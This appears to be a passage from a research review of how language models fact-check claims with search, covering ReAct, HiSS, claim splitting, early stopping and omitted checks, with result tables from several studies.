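Stopping early cut the cost of searching by a third without lowering the scores, so the repeated searches had contributed almost nothing. Asking the model to vary its queries did not help either. Stopping a model from repeating itself is easier than getting it to produce a better query. The model may need a better query to check a partly true claim, a category that Xie and colleagues' true-or-false labels do not allow for.

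### Guessing and stopping early

When a search leaves a gap, the model can search again, abstain or fill the gap from memory. One of Yao and colleagues' combinations deliberately falls back on memory, and it improved their results. But when a search fails to find a fact, the model's memory may well lack it too, and the next thought will look the same whether the model recalls the fact or invents it.

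In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models finish without enough evidence. They ran ReAct three times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires search and other tools. Claude Opus 4.7 then read each trace without seeing the reference answer and judged whether the evidence was complete and whether the model had admitted to guessing.

| ReAct on GAIA | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
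|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34.9% | 50.3% | 61.6% |
| Traces with complete evidence | 36.7% | 55.7% | 61.3% |
| Traces with admitted guessing | 37.6% | 23.1% | 21.0% |
| Wrong answers with admitted guessing | 52.2% | 40.1% | 47.0% |

Stronger models gathered more evidence, but even Opus 4.5 finished without complete evidence in nearly four out of ten traces. One in five of its correct answers also lacked complete evidence. The models were answering questions rather than checking news claims, and newer models have since replaced all three. The table also leaves out guesses that a model presented as fact. These would be closer to fact hallucination than admitted guesses, which at least warn the reader.

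A natural remedy is to have a model other than the one searching decide when to stop. In DeReAct, this second model records what the tools return, leaves out the first model's unverified reasoning, and rejects any final answer that the record does not support. With Opus 4.5 in both roles, the second model rejected 56% of proposed answers. Traces with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%, and admitted guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%. Accuracy rose by only one point, which is within the noise, and the average cost nearly tripled. With weaker models searching, accuracy rose by 4 to 6.5 points.

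As with HiSS, the reasoning traces improved more than the answers. The loop may still be worthwhile for fact-checking, since readers need to see why a claim is false.

### Dependence on the demonstrations

ReAct's results also depend on the examples in the prompt. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this in AlfWorld, a text game in which the model does household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. Yao and colleagues had used the same game and given the model two examples of the kind of task it had to do.

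Verma and colleagues first changed the thoughts in those examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the thoughts alternate with actions (as in ReAct), when they all come at the start, and when generic text replaces them and gives no information about the task.

| Model | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Generic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 |
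| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 |

Three of the four models did better when the examples did not alternate between thoughts and actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. This fits the GPT models but not Claude Opus, which lost almost half its successes when the thoughts had no useful content. They also found that performance fell sharply when the examples showed a different task from the one in the query, even though the tasks shared most of their actions.

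That study used a household game, which has a more fixed sequence of steps than a fact-check, so the result may not carry over to news claims. If it does, it is a problem because four demonstrations can't resemble every claim about budgets, crime, vaccines and old quotations. A model shown a budget claim settled with one search may stop after one search on a quotation that needs two. Zhang and Gao used the same demonstrations for every claim in a dataset and did not report whether ReAct did better on claims similar to the demonstrations.

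Training can reduce this dependence. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct traces that reached correct answers, and ReAct went from the worst of four methods on those models to the best. They suggest that training on traces with searches teaches models a general skill, how to find information, while training on answers alone mostly teaches them to memorise facts.

### Errors over a long search

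Deep research agents extend the loop to a much larger scale. They plan a search, read many pages, summarise what they have found, and repeat this until they write a report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the whole path for errors and not only the final report. They sort the errors into four types, whose initials spell PING:

- **Propagation:** the agent plans a step that relies on something it made up earlier.
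- **Intent:** the agent plans a step that departs from the question, or ignores one of its conditions.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves useful evidence but neglects it.
- **Grounding:** the agent writes a statement that its sources do not support (fabrication), or cites the wrong source for it (misattribution).

The researchers split each question into separate conditions, each plan into actions and each summary into single statements. A program then compared every statement with the retrieved pages. A statement counted as misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did, and as fabricated if no retrieved page supported it.

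Most of the scores are simple shares, such as fabricated statements divided by all statements. The noise score is more complicated. The program groups similar passages into clusters and ranks them by relevance to the question. Each cluster $c$ that the agent ignored adds a penalty of

$$\mathcal{P}_c=\frac{S_c\times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is the size of the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank (1 is the most relevant), and $N_c$ is the number of less relevant clusters that the agent did use. The program divides the total by the worst possible total, so the score runs from 0 to 1 and is not a share of anything.

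| Agent | Fabricated statements | Misattributed statements | Actions off the question | Conditions ignored | Actions built on earlier errors | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
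| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | – | – | – | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

(Grok does not display its plans, so there was nothing to score in three of the columns.)

These rates are high partly because Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on a large pool of questions, kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations, and added 25 with no answer. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. The checking program correctly classified 95.2% of claims on FEVER and 87.3% of a set of scientific claims. Its error rate is therefore about as large as some of the fabrication rates, so differences of a few points between agents may not be real.

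Fabrication here is close to fact hallucination but broader, because it includes true statements the agent remembered from training if no retrieved page supports them. An ignored condition is closest to an omitted step, but it covers only conditions the question states outright. A fact-checker who forgot to ask what "federal spending" includes would therefore not lose points.

For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the search. As the search went on, all the agents used fewer of the passages they retrieved, even when the later results were more relevant.

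The agents were also more likely to use points that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant clusters, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, though the large clusters were only marginally more relevant on average. This could matter a lot for news claims, because hundreds of pages may repeat a misleading chart while only one explains what the chart leaves out.

Half of the questions called for short answers, and 25 of these had no answer. Gemini recognised none of those 25 as unanswerable. Salesforce recognised 80% of them but answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly. OpenAI scored 28% on each group. Long searches evidently do not ensure that an agent will abstain when it should, and an agent that abstains often may still judge its evidence poorly.

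### Audits of public assistants

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that all six chatbots caught the falsehood in a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

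Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots debunked most of the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They may have the same weakness as CoT with one search, because they start from results for the user's own words. If those words assume that Ukraine bombed the monastery, the results are less likely to show who did.

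Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got less encouraging results in the same month. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects such as wars, AI-generated images and the royal family. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims.

Errors made after publication are harder to excuse because a correction was already online. The model may not have searched, may have searched without finding the article, or may have found it but relied on another source. Both audits judged the final answers, which do not show which of these happened. The audits also used different questions, so their results may differ because of the subjects. A well-known propaganda story usually has several published rebuttals, while a new fake image may have one or none.

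## Why parts of a claim go unchecked

A search can supply a missing fact only if the model looks for it. Neither CoT nor ReAct requires the model to list the points it has to check, so it can skip one without detecting the omission. Zhang and Gao also attribute ReAct's omissions to the model's failure to break the claim down.

The demonstrations may even teach the model to skip points. One uses the claim that Emerson Moser, Crayola's top crayon molder for almost 40 years, was colorblind. In the HiSS version, Zhang and Gao divide the claim into four parts: that Moser molded crayons at Crayola, that he worked there for almost 40 years, that he was the top molder, and that he was colorblind. The CoT version discusses only the colorblindness before giving the label. But according to a search result in the HiSS version, Moser was retiring after 35 years, a little short of "almost 40". A model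 that imitates the CoT version will tend to check the most interesting part of a claim and accept the rest.

### Stopping before the check is complete

In ReAct, the search ends when the model decides to finish. *Harness-Search* (2026) adds an auditor, a second component that checks this decision by trying to write an answer from the evidence collected so far. If information is missing or a step lacks support, the auditor identifies the gap and the search continues.

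Without such a test, partial evidence can easily look like enough. *HALT* (2026) compared stopping rules for search agents on questions that require several linked facts. One rule ended the search as soon as the evidence matched any one of the facts, even if the agent still lacked the others. It stopped in the first round on 77% of HotpotQA questions, 73% of questions in a similar dataset, and 42% in a dataset with longer chains of facts.

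Models that decide for themselves when to stop also stop too early. According to *DoGBench* (2026), the SeekBench study found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *DoGBench* also cites research suggesting that models may base the decision to stop on something superficial, such as the number of turns, without checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

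Pavlíček and colleagues observed something similar on real claims. Their agent chose its own searches for 100 AVeriTeC claims, and each claim had a small store containing only the annotators' questions and answers. The agent chose to end all 100 investigations, but in 31 of them it still listed an open question. For 78 claims, the evidence it selected for the final verdict included everything the annotators had used. A single search with the claim's own words did so for 99. Both methods got 65% of the verdicts right, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal that the agent had left evidence out.

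The first query can also leave parts of a claim unchecked. The model usually takes the query's words from the most prominent part of the claim. The results then concern that part, and the model reads them before writing its next thought. This may be why the agent that checked Paul Ryan's claim about two brewers searched for Miller and never for Anheuser-Busch. *SearchAuditor* (2026) lists two related failures in search agents: searching too narrowly, and settling early on an answer that meets only some of the requirements.

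A model is more likely to stop searching early when it finds a striking result. For example, nothing in Trump's Iowa speech would prompt a model to look for the words about nuclear weapons.

A program could require the model to report how much of the claim it has checked. Pavlíček and colleagues' program accepted a "supported" verdict only if the model reported that the evidence covered the claim's assertions. In their main test of 293 claims, this rule never changed a verdict. With a different model, it overturned 15 verdicts, most of which had been correct. The rule is weak because it relies on the model's own estimate of coverage, which leaves out any point the model missed.

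### The chance of checking every point

Even a model that rarely skips any particular point will often skip something. Suppose that a claim has four points, like the one about Moser, and that the model checks each with a probability of 0.85, independently of the others. The probability that it checks all four is

$$0.85^4\approx 0.52.$$

The model would therefore skip at least one check in almost half of its traces. To check all four points in 90% of traces, it would need about a 0.974 probability of checking each one.

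Treating the four checks as independent is a simplification. With the same average check rate of 85% per point, the model would check all four points in 85% of traces if it checked either all or none of them in each trace, but in only 40% if it never skipped more than one. Some points are also easier to overlook than others. A model that always checked three points and checked the fourth 40% of the time would still average 85% per point, but it would check all four in only 40% of traces.

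Claims in Chen and colleagues' sample had about three points on average. If the model checked each point in such a claim roughly three-quarters of the time, that would produce the omission rates of 53% and 60% among the wrong verdicts of 2023.

### How the labels change the harm

Whether skipping part of a claim leads to a wrong verdict depends partly on how the labels are defined. A claim that joins several statements with "and" is true only if all of them are true. The judging prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* applies this rule explicitly, so one refuted part is enough for "refuted", while "supported" requires evidence for the whole claim. A model that has found one false part can therefore skip the others without affecting the verdict.

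This no longer works once there is a label for partly true claims. The table shows what happens when a model checks only one part of a two-part claim and gives the whole claim that part's verdict. For simplicity, "half-true" here means one true part and one false part.

| Part the model checked | Part the model skipped | Model's verdict | Correct verdict with two labels | Correct verdict with three labels |
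|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | **False** | **Half-true** |
| False | True | False | False | **Half-true** |
| False | False | False | False | False |

(Bold marks the cases in which the model's verdict is wrong.)

With two labels, the model is wrong only when it skips the false part and labels the claim "true". With three labels, it can also be wrong after finding the false part, because it has not established that the other part is true.

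The same difference appears in a claim with four points, one of them false. If the only labels are true and false, a model that checks each point with a probability of 0.85 will find the false one and reach the right verdict 85% of the time. To establish that the claim is half-true, it must also confirm the other three points, and it checks all four only 52% of the time. It may still guess "half-true" correctly in some of the remaining cases.

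In Zhang and Gao's spending example, a model that checked only the military share could still have reached "false", but in their war example, skipping the nuclear part of the claim led towards "true".

PolitiFact's True rating also requires that a claim omit nothing significant, so checking every stated part is not enough. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes this requirement by defining each label. Zhang and Gao's prompts for LIAR list only the label names. A model that uses the everyday sense of "true" would not need to look for missing context. The definitions might help, but the model still has to work out what is missing.

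### Points the claim does not state

An implicit point is easier to miss than an explicit one because no words in the claim refer to it. A search query copied from the claim will not mention it either, so the results may not cover it.

| Implicit point | Example of a claim | What the checker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | Navy lawyers charged Nancy Pelosi with treason | The story came from a website that describes its content as satire |
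| Exact words | Trump said he loves war, "including with nukes" | The ad joined two separate remarks |
| Date | Miller is no longer an American company | Who owned the brewer in 2014, when Ryan said this |
| Comparison | Utility bills are higher under Obama | How fast they rose under the previous president |
| Missing context | Unemployment is at a 50-year low, so our policies are working | Whether the new jobs were secure, and who had stopped looking for work |

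Human fact-checkers know to look for these things. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) puts some of their methods into written guides for AI agents. The guide to quotations covers invented, shortened and spliced quotes and recommends searching for the original transcript. The guide to statistics covers tracing a number to its original source and checking how it was produced. Another guide covers how to decide when there is enough evidence.

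Missing context is probably the hardest of these points, because the checker first has to work out what the claim is meant to suggest. For *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) built a dataset of about 15,000 PolitiFact claims to study this. They marked each relevant sentence of evidence as present in the claim or hidden, meaning the claim does not mention it. They call hidden evidence critical if it would make the claim's implied message much less plausible.

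They then added a check for missing context to two existing methods. The check works in four steps:

1. A classifier separates the hidden evidence from the evidence already in the claim.
2. A language model infers the message that the claim is meant to convey.
3. The model lists assumptions behind that message and considers whether the message would survive if each one were false. The program then finds hidden evidence that bears on the important assumptions.
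4. The model reconsiders its original verdict in light of this evidence.

The test set had 2,000 claims, of which 406 were half-true (a class that here includes PolitiFact's Mostly True). The evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, without the paragraphs that explained the ruling.

| Method | Half-true claims the method recognised | Share of its "half-true" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
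| CoT | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| CoT with the context check | 79.3% | 48.5% |
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% |
| HiSS with the context check | 66.8% | 55.3% |

HiSS recognised about 154 of the 406 half-true claims by itself and about 271 with the check. It did worse than CoT, but the comparison is unfair because CoT ran on GPT-4o-mini and HiSS on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. HiSS by itself missed most of the half-truths even though it divides claims into parts and asks questions about each. For example, Sanders's claim about 85 million uninsured Americans has only one explicit part, so dividing up its wording would not reveal the problem.

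The utility-bill claim in the table comes from this test set. HiSS labelled it true because bills had risen during Obama's presidency. With the added check, the model inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies. It then found that electricity rates had risen faster under George W. Bush and changed the verdict to half-true.

Questioning more of a claim's assumptions can make verification worse overall. When Tang and colleagues added only the inferred message to HiSS, its F1 on half-true claims rose from 44.4 to 50.9. Adding the list of assumptions raised it to 61.2, but macro F1 fell from 64.7 to 61.7 because the method now cast doubt on too many claims that were not half-true. Keeping only the assumptions the message depended on raised macro F1 to 65.7, with almost no loss on half-true claims. Almost any claim leaves something out, so a checker also has to judge which omissions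 matter.

Models can miss an omission even when they are given the missing context. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) used 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture, to test open models that read text and images. The models often failed to compare the preview with its full context and so did not notice that it was misleading. In April 2026, *Debating the Unspoken*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, still described half-truths as a blind spot for systems built to catch explicit falsehoods.

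### Claims with an error in the background

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models check every part of a claim or only the most prominent one. Let a claim consist of the parts $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and let $E$ be the evidence. A full check accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every part:

$$\text{accept}\iff E\models c_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

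where $\models$ means "supports". The shortcut looks only at the most prominent part, $c^*$:

$$\text{accept}\iff E\models c^*.$$

To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues needed false claims whose most prominent part was true. They started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the evidence, three relationships between those facts, and three conclusions drawn from those relationships. It then altered one relationship or conclusion and wrote a claim based on the altered version, leaving the facts unchanged. One researcher checked the results and kept about 85% of them, or roughly 200 claims of each kind.

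One claim was about a breast cancer trial that accepted only Japanese women. It correctly gave the type of cancer and the minimum tumour size, but said that women of any ethnic background could join. A model that checked only the medical requirements would accept the claim.

The table shows how often eight models accepted false claims. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary false claims from the existing datasets, and the second is for claims with an error in the background.

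| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% → 11.3% | 7.0% → 9.0% | 7.5% → 12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9% → 15.3% | 8.0% → 17.5% | 15.5% → 26.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.9% → 23.2% | 12.0% → 23.0% | 12.2% → 36.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9% → 26.6% | 19.0% → 33.0% | 40.8% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% → 26.1% | 11.0% → 26.0% | 12.7% → 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4% → 17.7% | 8.5% → 16.5% | 9.4% → 23.9% |
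| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% → 13.8% | 7.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 15.3% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 8.9% → 14.1% |

Every model accepted more of the claims with a background error on all three datasets. Some differences are too small to mean much individually, such as GPT-5.4's two-point difference on tables, which amounts to four claims. Others are large, such as Gemini 3.0 Flash accepting about three times as many of the new claims about charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did comparatively well, but it accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, so some of its success came from rejecting claims in general. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

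The new claims were also longer, which could have made them harder. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style. The models did about as well on them as before, so length doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Many of the errors seem to come from failing to combine facts rather than from failing to look for them. In another experiment, giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help. They improved when they also received the relationships between the facts, and when they received the conclusions as well, they rejected nearly all the false claims about trials and tables. The error about the Japanese trial is closer to a plain omission, since a single sentence in the evidence refutes the claim.

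Liu and colleagues also had a language model score how thoroughly each trace about the clinical trials checked its claim. On the claims with background errors, traces that rightly rejected the claim scored 91 to 94 out of 100, while those that wrongly accepted it scored 63 to 71. This fits the idea that the models stopped checking too soon, but some of the gap arises because two of the four scoring criteria partly depend on the model's verdict, so a wrong acceptance tends to lower the score. The scores also agreed only moderately with a person's scores.

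When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to divide each claim and require support for every part, it rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones. They suspect that training teaches models to leave parts of a claim unchecked, because many tasks reward finding one piece of supporting evidence and few require checking that nothing is wrong. They did not test this explanation directly.

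The study used scientific claims and supplied the evidence, so its rates do not apply to news claims that a model has to research. The shortcut could matter more for news claims, because a model that ignores part of a claim will probably not search for evidence about that part.

### Why benchmarks rarely expose omissions

Most false claims in existing benchmarks contain one obvious error. In FEVER's altered sentences, for example, the change usually affects the main part of the claim, so a model that checks nothing else will find the error. If the claim is true, skipping the other parts does no harm because they are true as well. A model that checked only the main part of each claim could get a perfect score on a benchmark built entirely this way.

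*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* examined how GPT-4o-mini reasoned about 30,400 claim-document pairs from nine benchmark datasets. The study sorted the 24,100 reasoning traces with correct verdicts by type of reasoning. The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly matched or contradicted the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, although about half the examples in one dataset of news summaries required it. Checking a sequence of steps accounted for at most 0.9% of the traces in any dataset.

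Keeping only correct verdicts probably made the benchmarks look easier than they are, since the discarded fifth may have included many of the claims that required more than one passage. It also makes omissions harder to see, because a trace that matched one passage and left the rest of the claim unchecked would still count as a successful match if its verdict was right.

The study also trained a small, one-billion-parameter model on these traces and classified its errors on new examples. On the nine general datasets, the model failed to combine evidence from several sentences in 4.6% of all examples, and in another 5.3% it accepted a claim because the wording resembled the document's. On mathematical claims, where the answer more often depends on several facts, failure to combine them accounted for 22.7% of its errors. The 4.6% is therefore low partly because the general datasets seldom require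 such reasoning, and it does not measure how often models omit steps on news claims.

Yes-or-no labels also hide omissions. One claim in the study was that thermodynamics provides laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium. The document supported only the first. A model that found no support for mass conservation could correctly answer "no" without considering chemical equilibrium. The study recommends adding a label for partial support, which would at least require the model to establish that part of the claim is supported.

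## Splitting the claim and searching only when unsure

Zhang and Gao designed HiSS to prevent both failures. The model lists the parts of a claim before checking any, so it should skip fewer of them. It can also search when it is unsure of an answer, so it should invent fewer facts. Both failures were much less common with HiSS than with CoT or ReAct in the 2023 error counts.

### The procedure

A HiSS check is one long text that the model and a program take turns writing. It begins with four complete checks as demonstrations, followed by the new claim.

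1. The model splits the claim into subclaims that cover what it states outright. The model decides how many there are, and it may leave a simple claim whole.
2. The model writes a question about the first subclaim.
3. The program asks the model whether it is confident that it can answer, yes or no.
4. If the model writes "yes", it goes on to answer from memory. If it writes "no", the program enters the question into Google, removes fact-checks from the results and inserts the top remaining snippet.
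5. The model writes another question or moves on to the next subclaim.
6. After the last subclaim, the model writes a sentence that ends with a label, and the program reads the verdict from it.

The program has to interrupt the model because the demonstrations contain search results as well as questions and confidence answers, and a model that wrote without a pause would make up the search results too. OpenAI's interface allows a stop sequence, a string that ends the output as soon as the model writes it. The program first uses "Tell me if you are confident", the phrase that follows every question in the demonstrations, so the output stops once the model has written a question. The program then adds the full confidence question and changes the stop sequence to "no". If the model answers "no", the output stops again so that the program can search, and if it answers "yes", the model continues.

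The model writes its questions one at a time, so a later question can build on an earlier answer. In the demonstration about Bernie Sanders and the 85 million uninsured, the model does not split the claim. One question is how Sanders defined "no health insurance", and the answer mentions a report that also counts the underinsured. The next question is what that report found. Together, the questions address the claim's implicit point.

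Another demonstration is worse. The question is whether the politician Cheri Beasley supports tax increases, and the answer, marked as confident, is that she "supports student loan bailouts for the wealthy." That doesn't answer the question, and it sounds like a line from an attack ad. A model that imitates it may learn to give confident but irrelevant answers.

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, also uses questions, but to check the model's own draft. The model writes an answer, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers them separately so that it is less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes, and then revises the draft. Because the model uses only its memory, it can catch a slip but can't supply a fact it never learned.

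### What each part adds

Zhang and Gao removed or changed parts of HiSS and tested each version on RAWFC.

| Version | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Without splitting the claim | −1.5 |
| Without step-by-step questions | −2.9 |
| Without search | −4.6 (49.8) |
| Full HiSS, which searches when the model is unsure | 0 (54.4) |
| With a search for every question | +1.0 (55.4) |

The paper labels these scores F1, but its main results give HiSS an F1 of 53.9 and a recall of 54.4. The scores may therefore be recall, which on RAWFC is nearly the same as accuracy. If so, one point equals two of the 200 test claims, and HiSS got about three fewer claims right without the split.

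A difference of three claims could easily be chance. Even the drop of nine correct claims without search would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 20 claims that one version got right and the other got wrong, and Zhang and Gao don't report that number. The order of the results is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish how much each part matters.

Without search, HiSS still scored about as well as ReAct did with search (49.8 for F1, 48.5 for recall). The questions may therefore help the model use what it already knows.

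### Whether the model knew when to search

The model generated 934 questions for the 200 claims and reported confidence on 690 of them (74%). The program searched for the other 244, a little more than one search per claim. Zhang and Gao note that searching for all 934 added only one point. They infer that the model could answer accurately when it reported confidence, and that these reports were reasonably reliable.

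The results do suggest that the confidence question picked out useful searches. The 244 searches the model asked for added 4.6 points, while the 690 it had declined added 1.0, so each requested search was worth about 13 times as much. (The comparison is rough, because each answer affects the next question and the versions did not ask exactly the same ones.)

But this doesn't show that the confident answers were right. Suppose that 20% of them, or 138, were wrong, that a search would correct half of those, and that one correction in ten would turn a wrong verdict into a right one. That would fix about seven verdicts. If misleading snippets made five right verdicts wrong, always searching would get two more claims right overall, which is the one-point gain that Zhang and Gao found. These numbers are invented but plausible, because the program supplied only one snippet per search and models'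 verdicts often do not follow from their intermediate answers.

A better test would check the 690 answers directly, or have the model answer the same question with and without a search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) makes the second kind of comparison for search agents. It estimates a model's uncertainty from 32 conclusions and compares the accuracy of conclusions drawn from the same point with and without the retrieved evidence. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose for each model tested, but the relationship varied enough that each model needed its own conversion from uncertainty to reliability. We can therefore infer little from text-davinci-003's "yes" answers about how far to trust a "yes" from another model.

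### Published verdicts in the search results

The filter that keeps published verdicts out of the search results looks for certain words in web addresses. Zhang and Gao give "fact check" and "fact-checking" as examples. PolitiFact's addresses contain "factchecks" as one word, which the filter would miss unless its list included that spelling.

A list of this kind can't filter out a news article or forum post that repeats PolitiFact's ruling at an ordinary web address. ReAct and CoT with one search used the same search engine, so leaks could have raised their scores too. But HiSS ran more searches than the single-search method, so it had more chances to find a verdict.

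The filter also can't remove anything from the model's memory. LIAR came out five years before text-davinci-003, whose training data may well have included many of the fact-checks. The model could have recalled some of its 690 confident answers from PolitiFact or Snopes. This is another reason not to assume the model would be equally reliable about this week's news.

### How people rated the explanations

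Three people rated explanations for 34 claims on a scale of 1 to 3. They compared HiSS's traces with explanations from journalists and from CofCED, an earlier system trained for the task.

| Criterion | Journalists | HiSS | CofCED | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of important points | 2.65 | 2.63 | 1.99 | 0.36 |
| No redundancy | 2.72 | 2.25 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 2.75 | 2.44 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
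| Overall | 2.69 | 2.54 | 1.74 | 0.38 |

Zhang and Gao conclude that HiSS covers a claim as well as journalists do. The gap in coverage is about two rating points out of 102 ratings, so the raters didn't prefer the journalists by much. But the raters agreed poorly with one another about what counted as good coverage.

None of the criteria is accuracy. An explanation could cover every point with invented facts and still get a high rating. The raters also didn't see traces from CoT or ReAct, so the ratings don't show that HiSS omits less than those methods. (It is not even clear which claims they rated, because the text gives the dataset as LIAR and the table gives it as RAWFC.)

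### Results of splitting in later studies

Later studies tested splitting on more claims, usually with a simpler design than HiSS. In that design, one model splits the text, a search finds evidence for each part, a second model (the verifier) scores how well the evidence supports the part, and a program combines the scores.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three methods of splitting a claim with leaving it whole. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall on supported and unsupported texts, so 50% is no better than guessing.

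| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the methods raised the weaker verifier's score by about two points, while all three lowered the stronger one's. Results on the longer ChatGPT answers were mixed. FActScore, which splits most finely, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points. Hu and colleagues also tested 400 PolitiFact claims, counting those rated half-true or worse as unsupported. On these claims, GPT-4o-mini reached only 59.4% with VeriScore and 58.1% with FActScore.

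Other results suggest that a strong verifier gains little from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 when it checked a claim's parts separately, at two to four times the cost. Real-world claims about numbers may be an exception. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro F1 on such claims by 31.6%. A claim that compares two quantities needs evidence about both, and one search may not find it.

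#### Why errors add up

Hu and colleagues describe splitting as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for its parts. Let $e_r$ be the chance that one search misleads the verifier, $E_r$ the accumulated chance over all the searches, and $E_d$ the chance of an error in the split. Splitting helps if

$$A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r) > A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

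Suppose the verifier is right about 75% of whole claims and 90% of single parts, and that $e_r$ and $E_d$ are both 5%. Without splitting, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95, or 71%. If each search goes wrong independently and one bad search spoils the verdict, accuracy with $n$ parts is

$$0.90\times 0.95\times 0.95^n,$$

which is 77% for two parts, 73% for three and 70% for four. Splitting into two helps, and splitting into four does slight harm. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, so the example shows only how the trade-off works.

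They tested its main prediction by joining up to nine single-sentence statements and having GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For a single statement, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. News claims are short, so splitting helps them less than it helps long answers.

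#### Evidence for each part

HiSS searches separately for each question the model is unsure of, and this may matter more than the split itself. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving each part its own evidence. The researchers split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labelled each subclaim and marked the passages in news articles that supported their label. A reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, except for rumours that nobody had verified.

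| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
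| Subclaims with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

(The last two rows appear to come from a smaller set of rumours.)

Splitting produced a clear gain, 0.063, only when the model had both separate evidence and the correct label for every part. A real fact-checker doesn't have those labels in advance. When the model used its own labels, the gain was about 0.03, roughly the size of the variation between runs. That setup is the closest to HiSS, except that people had picked out the evidence, which should make the task easier.

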